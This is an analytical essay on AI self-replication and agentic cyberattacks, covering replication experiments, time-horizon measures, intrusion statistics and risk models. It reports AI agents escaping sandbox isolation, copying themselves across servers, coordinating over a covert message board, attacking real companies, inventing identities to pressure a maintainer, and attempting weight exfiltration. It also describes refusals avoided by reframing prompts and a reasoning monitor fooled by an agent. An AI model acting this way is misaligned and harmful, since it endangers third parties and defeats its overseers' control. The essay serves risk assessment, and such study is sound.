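In the 2025 paper *Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention*, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested self-replication as one continuous task instead of as separate skills. According to Air and colleagues, an agent running Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, succeeded 70% of the time when it had direct access to the target machine, its own weights, and an instruction to replicate.

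The title accurately describes what happened after the agent started. But people had already supplied the goal, the weights and the machine, which left the agent a job that a system administrator would consider routine.

The result still matters because every route to replication includes this job, so a model that couldn't do it would be easy to rule out. The Fudan team showed that even a model anyone could download was able to do it. But their critics are right that the test skipped the stages where other people get in the way, such as a developer guarding its weights or a server's owner keeping intruders out.

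Air and colleagues at Palisade Research started their experiment one stage earlier, so the agent had to break into the target before copying anything. They supplied less than the Fudan experiment did, but still a lot.

| Stage | What the researchers supplied | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting the goal | An instruction to break in, take a login and copy the model | Comply |
| Obtaining the weights | The files, on the machine where the agent started | Find them |
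| Finding a target | The name and web address of a server with suitable chips | Nothing |
| Breaking in | One easy flaw, a login stored behind it, and no defences | Find and exploit the flaw, then log in |
| Copying | Enough disk space and a connection between the machines | Move the files, install the software and get the copy to answer |
| Repeating the attack | Another prepared server under the same name | Start again from the copy |
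| Paying and staying unnoticed | A machine already paid for, and nobody watching | Nothing |

The open-weight models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models copied a Qwen model instead because their developers keep their weights private. The scores for Claude and GPT therefore measure how well they can install another developer's model on a hacked server, which is worth knowing about but is not self-replication.

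The next table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Took full control of the server | Produced a working copy | Share of captured servers that ended up with a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% | 57% |

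The flaw was so easy to exploit that the three Claude models broke in almost every time. Giving them direct access, as the Fudan study did, would hardly have changed their scores. The rise in those scores from 6% to 81% between May 2025 and February 2026 came from the copying stage, one of the two weak stages in RepliBench in 2025. That weakness seems to be largely gone, at least when nothing on the machine obstructs copying. Palisade didn't test persistence, the other weak stage.

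The break-in did matter for Qwen3.6-27B, which failed to get in on 42% of its runs. If the servers it couldn't break into were no harder to copy onto than the rest, direct access would have raised its success rate from 33% to about 57%. That is still below the 70% that the Fudan team reported for an older model from the same family. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at copying files, and the two teams used different harnesses and machines, so comparing these figures doesn't show which model is better.

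The choice of final stage also changes the result. Claude Opus 4.5 started the copy in 70% of its runs, but the copy answered a request in only 16%. A tester who stopped counting one step earlier would have reported a success rate more than four times as high. One intermediate milestone was unnecessary. On a second server, the flaw let agents run commands directly, so some took full control without using the stolen login, and the paper's table gives that step a pass rate of 119%.

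Part of the failure rate came from the test itself. Air and colleagues had the open-weight models divide the work between two agents so that neither would run out of room for its transcript. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the server in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15 of them. The researchers added this handoff, and a better harness might remove it. After the second agent started, failures usually came from a full transcript or a file transfer that timed out.

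The harness probably made the models look worse at copying than they are. The easy flaw made them look better at breaking in, because real web applications seldom store a login to the underlying machine where the agents found it, and an intruder would usually need several more steps.

### From one copy to many

One copy is a limited danger, because its owner can switch it off. Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They saved each successful copy as the agent had left it, then launched an attack on another server from that copy. This avoids a starting state tidier than the agent would produce itself. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

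Multiplying these gives about a 1 in 930 chance of getting through all three. Yet in a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of three, copying itself from one machine in Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single instruction. This model had a 33% success rate on the first server in the main experiment, which would suggest about a 4% chance of three successes in a row. The result may have been luck, or the real machines may have been easier to work with. One completed chain proves that this is possible under those conditions, but it is weak evidence of how often it would happen.

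A single unbroken chain is also the wrong measure of spread, because a copy that fails on one server can try another. The number of copies grows if each one makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down. At a 33% success rate, a copy needs to find more than three suitable servers, and at 6% it needs more than sixteen. Time would not be much of an obstacle, since each replication took 30 to 60 minutes and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. An owner whose expensive chips suddenly became busy would probably notice sooner, but even one day is enough time for two dozen attempts.

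Whether an agent spreads may depend on how many suitable servers it can find, and the experiment supplied them. A target needs chips with enough memory to run the model and, for the largest Qwen model, 119 gigabytes of free disk space. Few machines on the internet meet these requirements. Air and colleagues think that finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is likely to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this. More machines would be suitable for smaller models. Qwen3.6-27B already runs on a single chip that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent.

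Supplying the weights is fair for an open-weight model, since anyone can download them. In some runs, the agents downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from their own machine, without anyone suggesting it. For a closed model, copying the weights off the developer's servers could be the hardest stage.

A closed model might try to avoid that stage by training a new model on its own answers. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, studied this among several ways for language models to reproduce. Small models can replicate and even evolve, but it is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by training a new one on its answers. To make a full copy of itself, a closed model would therefore still need its original weights.

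Air and colleagues conclude that autonomous self-replication "is no longer hypothetical". This is compatible with the UK AI Security Institute's earlier view that it was unlikely to succeed in the real world, because the two statements assume different starting points. Palisade's evidence supports the claim that several public models can copy themselves to a weakly protected server with the right chips, and sometimes carry on from there, if someone gives them the instruction, the files and the server's address. How much this worries a reader should depend mostly on who could supply those conditions.

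Developers have given replication tests less weight. By Palisade's account, Anthropic at first required stronger safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication, reduced the capability to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases. At either company, passing a replication test would no longer be enough on its own to require stronger safeguards.

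### Ability under instruction and attempts without it

For a system that acts without instructions, the chance that it replicates in a given session is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Tests such as Palisade's estimate the chance of success if it tries, because they instruct the system to replicate and it almost always tries unless it refuses.

Supplying the resources and the goal suits a claim about misuse, because somebody who wants to release a self-spreading program will write the instruction, pay for the first machine and choose a model that fits on common hardware. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs on the first server. It succeeded in 19% of the remaining runs, or 7% of all 124. But Air and colleagues could often avoid refusals by describing the task as a security competition or a safety test, and a user can retrain an open-weight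 model not to refuse. The 19% is therefore the better estimate for a determined attacker, while the 7% applies when someone gives the unmodified model these particular prompts.

An instructed test is less informative about a system acting on its own initiative, and the missing number is only part of the reason. Palisade's prompt outlined a plan to exploit the server, take the login, and start a second agent to do the copying. A system that came up with the goal itself would also need to devise the plan. But it might start somewhere much better than a test machine, such as inside its developer's network. The success rate from an instructed test may therefore be too high or too low for a system acting on its own.

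Researchers have looked for unprompted replication attempts in ordinary testing and found none. The UK AI Security Institute had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, even as their scores on the instructed tasks rose from 5% to 60%. This is good evidence that the tendency didn't simply grow along with the ability. But it doesn't show that the tendency is negligible, because companies run models so many times. If a tester saw no attempts in 3,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model handling ten million sessions a day would make 10,000 attempts daily.

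The rate also depends on the situation. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The attempt rate rose at least seventyfold because the researchers taught the model to expect a future that conflicted with the values it had already learned.

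The 0.5% control rate and the 80% rate are both misleading as general figures for the model, because each was measured in a particular situation. Estimating the rate in real use would require knowing how often such situations come up, and the researchers designed theirs to provoke a reaction. The experiment is strong evidence that a low rate in one setting doesn't carry over to another.

Other experiments supply a goal that copying can help achieve. Air and colleagues mention *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they could control a cluster of servers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes two versions of a similar test. In the first, the agent has to keep a service running as demand rises and falls, and can do this by giving the existing copy more resources.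 In the newer version, an automatic process keeps shutting copies down to free up resources, so the agent faces a persistent threat of termination.

An agent that makes extra copies of itself in such a test may only be doing its job. Engineers routinely start more copies of a busy service, and an operator who asked for constant availability might want the agent to do the same. It is more worrying if the agent ignores a limit on resources or an instruction not to spread, which the framework also names as a risk. If the test sets no such limit, the attempt rate counts good service together with behaviour that an operator would want to know about.

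A cleaner experiment would keep the machines and tools the same and change only the goal. One group of runs would be told to replicate, a second to keep a service available, a third to do the same with a firm limit of one copy, and a fourth to work on something unrelated. The tester would report how often agents in each group tried to replicate and, separately, how often an attempt succeeded. If hardly any agents in the third group broke the limit, the copying in the second would look like agents following instructions. If many did, the instruction to keep the service running would have been enough to make agents copy themselves despite an explicit limit.

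Even the fourth group would be partly artificial, because the tools for replicating would be within easy reach. That is reasonable when attempts are rare, since an agent that has no opportunity can't reveal a tendency. But it would overestimate how often an agent attempts replication when it has to look for the opportunity first. The unplanned behaviour of agents during 2026 provides a different kind of evidence, because nobody had arranged the opportunity.

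### Time horizons combine tasks, not stages

METR now measures autonomy mainly with time horizons, which don't describe a threat. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers run each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then fit a curve relating the agent's success rate to human completion time and find where it crosses 50%. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works by itself for 12 hours.

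Unlike RepliBench, which divides one feared outcome into parts, METR's suite collects unrelated tasks of different lengths, and nothing an agent does in one affects the next. Each task is meant to be a coherent piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could split the problems and finish in an hour. A long task might be debugging a complicated system, where each fix uncovers another problem and the agent has to remember what it has tried.

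The latest models are almost too capable for this measure to work. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported in March that METR's estimate had risen from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite had few very long tasks, and METR had to guess how long a person would need for many of them. In January, METR (2026) had noted that its revised suite contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

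In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

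The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A claim that a given chain is still out of reach depends on the horizon itself, so a reliable doubling time gives it only limited support.

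Equal multiples are not equal steps, either, since Nguyen and Fithian found almost no rise in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes.

Critics argue that horizons are far shorter on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons he extrapolated from a combined index of benchmark scores. For the best models on September 1, 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. He puts that at 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes.

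METR never measured the 26.7 hours, so some of that gap comes from comparing an extrapolation with observed work. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But METR agrees that agents do worse on messier work than on its own tasks, which are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

The gap applies less clearly to dangerous capabilities. Much office work is hard to score because people disagree about what a good result looks like, but an intruder knows whether a password works, and a replicating agent can check whether its copy answers. In that respect, a cyberattack is more like METR's tasks than like a research project. It is messier than METR's tasks in other ways, since defenders may respond to what the agent does.

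### Reading a horizon as evidence about a chain

Suppose a security expert would need 12 hours to carry out a certain attack from start to finish, and an agent has a 12-hour horizon. This implies a 50% success rate for the agent only if the attack resembles a typical 12-hour task from METR's suite, with a similar mix of skills, a similar relation between human time and difficulty, and nobody resisting.

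Even if all of this holds, the answer is imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes horizons of both 5.3 and 66 hours. Under the constant-hazard model, in which every minute of a task carries the same risk of failure, an agent would complete the attack 21% of the time if its true horizon were 5.3 hours and 88% of the time if it were 66 hours.

Human time can also be a poor measure of difficulty at a single stage. A person with a passport can pass a bank's identity check in ten minutes, so the check adds almost nothing to the expert's total time. An AI system, which has no passport, would have to forge one, steal an identity or persuade somebody to help, and the 12-hour estimate includes none of that. Human time is a particularly bad guide to stages that are quick for people because of who they are or what they own, and resource acquisition has many such stages.

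METR's time horizon also leaves out the choice of goal, because METR tells its agents what to achieve, as Palisade did. A long horizon is therefore evidence about what an agent could do for a person who gave it a harmful goal, but not evidence that the agent would adopt such a goal on its own.

One of METR's assumptions does suit an attack. The human times came from skilled people with little background on the task, like a new contractor, and an intruder is also new to the network. An employee would be faster, so the same horizon would correspond to an attack that takes an insider less time.

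The most serious obstacle to a rule-out claim is the variation between tasks of the same length. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attack of that length could fall into any of these groups, and the horizon alone can't show which. To find out, a tester has to run the attack, or at least its most doubtful stages, from a starting point the agent could plausibly reach.

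## What real intrusions and testing accidents show

Records of real attacks can help check whether a tester's starting point is plausible. Companies that investigate break-ins tally the methods intruders used to get in, and AI developers can see what attackers ask their models to do. In 2026, agents also attacked real systems during tests that should have been harmless.

### How intruders get in

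Two security companies, Google's Mandiant and Britain's Sophos, publish yearly figures on the cases they handle. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers attacks that Mandiant investigated during 2025. *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases that Sophos handled between November 2024 and October 2025.

| Way in | Mandiant | Sophos |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% | 16% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 42% |
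| Phishing by email or phone | 17% | 6% |
| Guessing passwords by brute force | Part of "other" (13%) | 16% |
| Taking over another group's foothold | 10% | Not separate |

The companies sort cases differently. Sophos files a case under compromised credentials when it knows the intruder had a valid login but not how the intruder got it, so some of its 42% may have started with phishing or a purchase. That can't explain the whole difference, because Mandiant's stolen credentials and phishing together come to 26%, less than its 32% for exploited flaws. The victims also differ. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees make up 84% of Sophos's cases, while technology and finance companies are the most common in Mandiant's. When Mandiant looked only at break-ins to cloud systems, exploited flaws fell to 6% and phishing by phone was the most common way in, at 23%. The right starting point for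 a test therefore depends on the target.

Both sets of figures come from the companies' own caseloads, which cover organisations that noticed a problem and got help. Mandiant's percentages also leave out cases where it couldn't identify how the attacker got in.

A more basic limit is that investigators mostly see intrusions that at least partly succeeded, so the figures show which routes successful intruders used, not how often each route works. Suppose attackers try 1,000 stolen logins and 42 work, while 16 out of 100 attempts to exploit a flaw succeed. Logins would account for more than twice as many break-ins, even though exploit attempts were nearly four times as likely to succeed. The table therefore can't provide real values to replace the invented 5% chance of getting in, or the 80% chance that a bought login works, in the network attack example.

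The figures do help to show which attackers a test represents. An agent that starts inside the network is like an intruder who takes over another group's foothold. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (Mandiant, 2026) reports that intruders got in this way in 30% of ransomware cases, compared with 10% of all cases, so assumed initial access is a fair condition for a test about ransomware gangs. An attacker with a stolen login starts outside and may face a second check, such as a code sent to the employee's phone, although Sophos found this protection missing or incomplete in 59% of its incidents. Assumed initial access skips a stage that intruders who exploited a flaw had to pass.

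That stage often doesn't require finding a new flaw. In 52 cases, Sophos could confirm which flaw the intruders used, and the median attack came 322 days after the software's maker had published a warning or a patch. A single flaw in SonicWall's software accounted for two thirds of these cases, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. But the long delay supports giving agents descriptions of known flaws, as one-day tests do.

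Mandiant also reports that groups that specialise in breaking in now often install the next group's preferred tools during the first infection, so a test that starts from a stable, well-equipped foothold can be realistic. The median time from the break-in to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant takes this to mean that the groups work together directly instead of selling access later on underground markets. An established gang can count on such partners, but a newcomer or an AI system acting alone may not have any.

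Intruders went unnoticed for a median of three days in Sophos's cases and 14 days in Mandiant's. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours, well under both. That makes a range without defenders somewhat less artificial, but the Sophos and Mandiant figures come mostly from human intruders, and an agent that sets off more alarms might be detected sooner.

### What people asked AI to do

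Incident responders saw little AI in these cases. Sophos verified one use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video, and Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. But Sophos says it is nearly impossible to prove that a model wrote a phishing email. The company that runs the model can more easily see when attackers use it.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network. Most people who reached a live network must have moved between its machines without using Claude.

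This is weak evidence about what Claude could do at the later stages, because it only shows what people asked for. Some of them may never have got into a network, and others may have had tools that already worked. Anthropic also chose only accounts that it had caught and that had left enough detail to classify. In the second half of the period, Guru and colleagues saw fewer requests to develop tools and more to look up accounts inside a network or automate data theft.

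In an espionage operation that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the model did much more of the work. The attackers chose the objectives and built a harness that connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools. Claude did the reconnaissance, exploited weaknesses, moved between machines and stole data, deciding what to do next and what to collect. The operation compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

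It used 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue, and dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk each used about as many. Guru and colleagues say it stood out because the harness let the model link the techniques into one attack. Counting techniques therefore has the same weakness as counting completed steps on a cyber range.

Anthropic gave the operation its maximum risk score of 100. The score is the sum of separate ratings for the attacker, the model's contribution and the impact, not a probability of success. Guru and colleagues added the ratings instead of multiplying them so that an account would still stand out if one rating was zero.

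The operation shows that a 2025 model could take a real attack through several stages when people gave it a harness and a goal. It is poor evidence about what novices could do, since they may be unable to build such a harness. It also can't show what a model would do without human direction, because people directed the operation.

### Three accidents in 2026

Three organisations later reported that agents under test had gone after real targets nobody had given them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers tests that were set up incorrectly, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test runs that led the institute to pause its riskiest cyber tests. All three organisations had turned off or reduced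 the safeguards that come with released models.

| Tester | Internet access | Scale | Most serious outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Off, but agents got around the isolation | Many agents sharing what they found | Administrator-level access at Hugging Face and theft of limited private data |
| Anthropic | Left on by mistake, though the prompt told agents it was off | Seven runs in four incidents | Access to a security vendor's database; in another incident, deletion of a real company's records |
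| UK AISI | Deliberately on | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Attempt to add malicious code to a public software project, which a person refused |

OpenAI's agents were supposed to attack software inside isolated virtual computers. They found a way onto the internet through an internal service for installing software packages, which they also used as a message board. Agents working on separate tasks then shared credentials and discoveries. An unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Agents also took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

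Nobody had given these agents a foothold, a login or the company's name, so they had to complete the stages that most cyber tests skip. This refutes any claim that AI agents can't break into a working technology company without human direction. But the agents ran on a highly capable model with reduced safeguards and, by OpenAI's account, used an incredibly large amount of reasoning effort, so the intrusion doesn't show that a cheaper model could do the same.

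The accident also shows how little a failed test can rule out. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved before the accident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. Past scores on these tasks showed only failures, yet agents stuck on them attacked Hugging Face in search of the answers. *Declare and Justify* warned about this kind of alternative route.

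Sharing results also undermines the assumption that each run starts afresh. The message board let progress outlast any single run. OpenAI happened to erase the board when it rebuilt the service in July, but the agents soon set up another. In the UK AISI incident, one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Success rates from isolated runs could greatly underestimate how often a group of agents like this would succeed.

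A faulty set-up connected Anthropic's agents to the real internet, so they didn't have to bypass any barriers to reach it. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access and didn't specify which systems were in scope. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and it used credentials from one of them to reach the vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

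At first, Anthropic described these events as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated. After a fuller review, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that view. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 received individual pieces of the same evidence without the earlier context, they were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. The false instruction only partly excuses the behaviour.

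In the UK AISI incident, agents had a hard hacking challenge and no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several identities to pressure a software project's volunteer maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

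Since the attack failed, this incident is better evidence of what an agent will try than of what it can achieve. Part of the cause was a mistake in the test prompt, which in a number of runs made it look as if the challenge had no permitted solution. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

These accidents provide little evidence about whether a model would adopt a harmful goal of its own, because every agent had been told to hack something. Anthropic found that its models never stopped pursuing the exercise they had been given. The agents did choose their own targets and methods, but that is a smaller step than choosing to attack.

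### Replaying the attack

If Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer only because it believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They went back to the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code, edited the summary of earlier work that it relied on, and let it continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation.

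After about four edits suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider, Mythos 5 usually said when asked directly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 such edits. Adding an explicit order not to attack cut the attacks to 3 of 25 samples.

The 100% rate comes from replays that started with the model's summary, which already contained a target and a plan. It therefore measures how hard it is to stop an attack that is under way, not how often one begins. In the original test, 34 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included no unsanctioned action. The order not to attack also appeared in the summary, where a model may give it less weight than an instruction in the original prompt.

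Anthropic ran similar experiments on its own Mythos 5 incident. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Information alone was therefore enough to stop the model in Anthropic's experiments but not in the other team's, possibly because the two teams used different attacks and different edits.

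Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how widespread the behaviour was. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
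| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack if the opportunity were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly held back on grounds of scope or harm. However, the newer Claude models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

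GPT-6 Astra's 32% figure could be wrong in the opposite direction. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated, and it might act differently if it treated the target as real. But Mythos 5 also described its real victim as simulated, so a model's statement that nobody will get hurt is a poor reason to dismiss the result.

### Why incidents give no success rate

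A single success refutes a claim that something can't happen under the same conditions, but estimating how often it will happen takes a known number of comparable attempts, which the accidents don't provide. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. In the first scan of its own tests, Anthropic found six runs with unauthorised access among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude could have had internet access, or about 1 in 23,500.

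The first figure is about 5,000 times the second, and neither is a rate for ordinary use. The 43 runs used one model on a difficult challenge with open internet access. The 141,000 runs covered several models and many tasks, and Claude may not have had a working connection in all of them. Even for UK AISI's set-up, 43 independent runs would give a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. The true uncertainty is larger because some agents built on what earlier ones had left.

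The missing safeguards also limit the conclusions. A break-in by an unprotected model refutes a claim about what the model can do, but not necessarily one about the protected version a developer sells. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked its three main incidents. The finding offers some reassurance about ordinary customers, although a persistent agent might have looked for another way after the first block. It doesn't cover someone who steals the model or tests inside the company. One of Anthropic's monitors that reads a model's reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's argument that the target was simulated.

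The number of known incidents is also a minimum. An OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the company didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20. Anthropic's first scan missed an incident from January, which staff found only while collecting transcripts for METR. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious.

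Such accidents have continued elsewhere despite tighter controls at these three organisations. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026, in which agents in another company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff. The agents didn't reach any private data.

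## From stage results to a statement of risk

Estimates of how much harm a model is likely to cause have to rely on test results, because incidents don't show what fraction of attempts succeed. A statement of risk also needs to cover who might cause the harm, how often they will try and how much damage each success would do.

We can use a hypothetical test to compare several ways of turning stage results into a statement of risk. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent can carry out a ransomware attack, which locks a company's files until the company pays. The agent makes 50 runs against a simulated company with no defenders, and starts each run with an employee's login. The tester stops every run that reaches the file servers, so nobody learns whether the agent could have locked the files.

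| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Getting in | Supplied |
| Gaining administrator rights | 40 of 50 runs |
| Reaching the file servers and backups | 20 of those 40 runs |
| Locking the files before anyone reacts | Not tested |

The agent got from the login to the servers in 40% of its runs. If real companies resemble this one, its chance of completing the whole attack from outside could be anything from zero to 40%.

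### Success in a test is not yet risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object to treating a figure like this 40% as evidence of risk. A risk assessment identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard but only partly shows how often it will occur, because that also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool. Adoption depends on whether the tool cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, requires little skill and gets past existing defences. The damage depends on who the attackers are and what they want.

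Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models can write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Another organisation's phishing count dropped suddenly in March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. They conclude that writing the emails is probably not what limits phishing. Researchers may even have been wrong to test for convincing writing, since by one account scammers write clumsy emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply.

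This evidence is old, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools. The espionage operation that Anthropic reported in November 2025 shows that some capable attackers have since adopted them. But their main point still holds. A gang that already gets from a login to the servers 90% of the time would do worse on each attack with an agent that succeeds 40% of the time. But if the agent let the gang attack ten times as many companies, the gang would succeed more than four times as often overall.

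### From a benchmark score to an annual loss

In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, tried to add the missing parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), which Swanda co-authored, presents nine risk models. Each starts with a scenario with an attacker, a target and a method. In one, a moderately skilled criminal group breaks into small companies through flaws in their public-facing software, then steals and locks their data. The others range from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state.

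The researchers then divide the attack into stages, using a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. They leave out any tactic whose failure would not clearly end the attack. In some scenarios they set the probability of success at scouting the target and preparing tools to 100%, because failure at either stage means the attack never starts, which lowers the number of attempts rather than their success rate.

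The expected annual loss is the product of four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Murray and colleagues first use incident data, case studies and expert review to estimate these factors for a world without useful AI. They then ask how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given level of ability. They measure that ability by the hardest task the model can solve on BountyBench or on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks.

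For the scenario about small companies, nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates. For each of ten factors at five levels of task difficulty, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. They discussed their answers and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

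Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. It turns each expert's ranges into probability distributions, then repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the annual loss is. Drawing from one expert at a time keeps a pessimist's answers together instead of mixing them with an optimist's.

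*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) gives an example of the kind of claim that should result: if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, one can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion.

Two shortcuts can bias the estimated chance that an attack succeeds. Experts estimate the chance of passing each stage given success at the stage before, which satisfies the chain rule only if an attacker who passed that earlier stage must have passed all the ones before it. The researchers also don't ask how AI would change stages that already succeed at least 85% of the time. If an attack had four stages at 85%, raising them all to 100% would nearly double its overall chance of success, but the estimate would not include this increase.

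### Where the judgement enters

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, but this drop is weak evidence that AI made those attacks less dangerous. The simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

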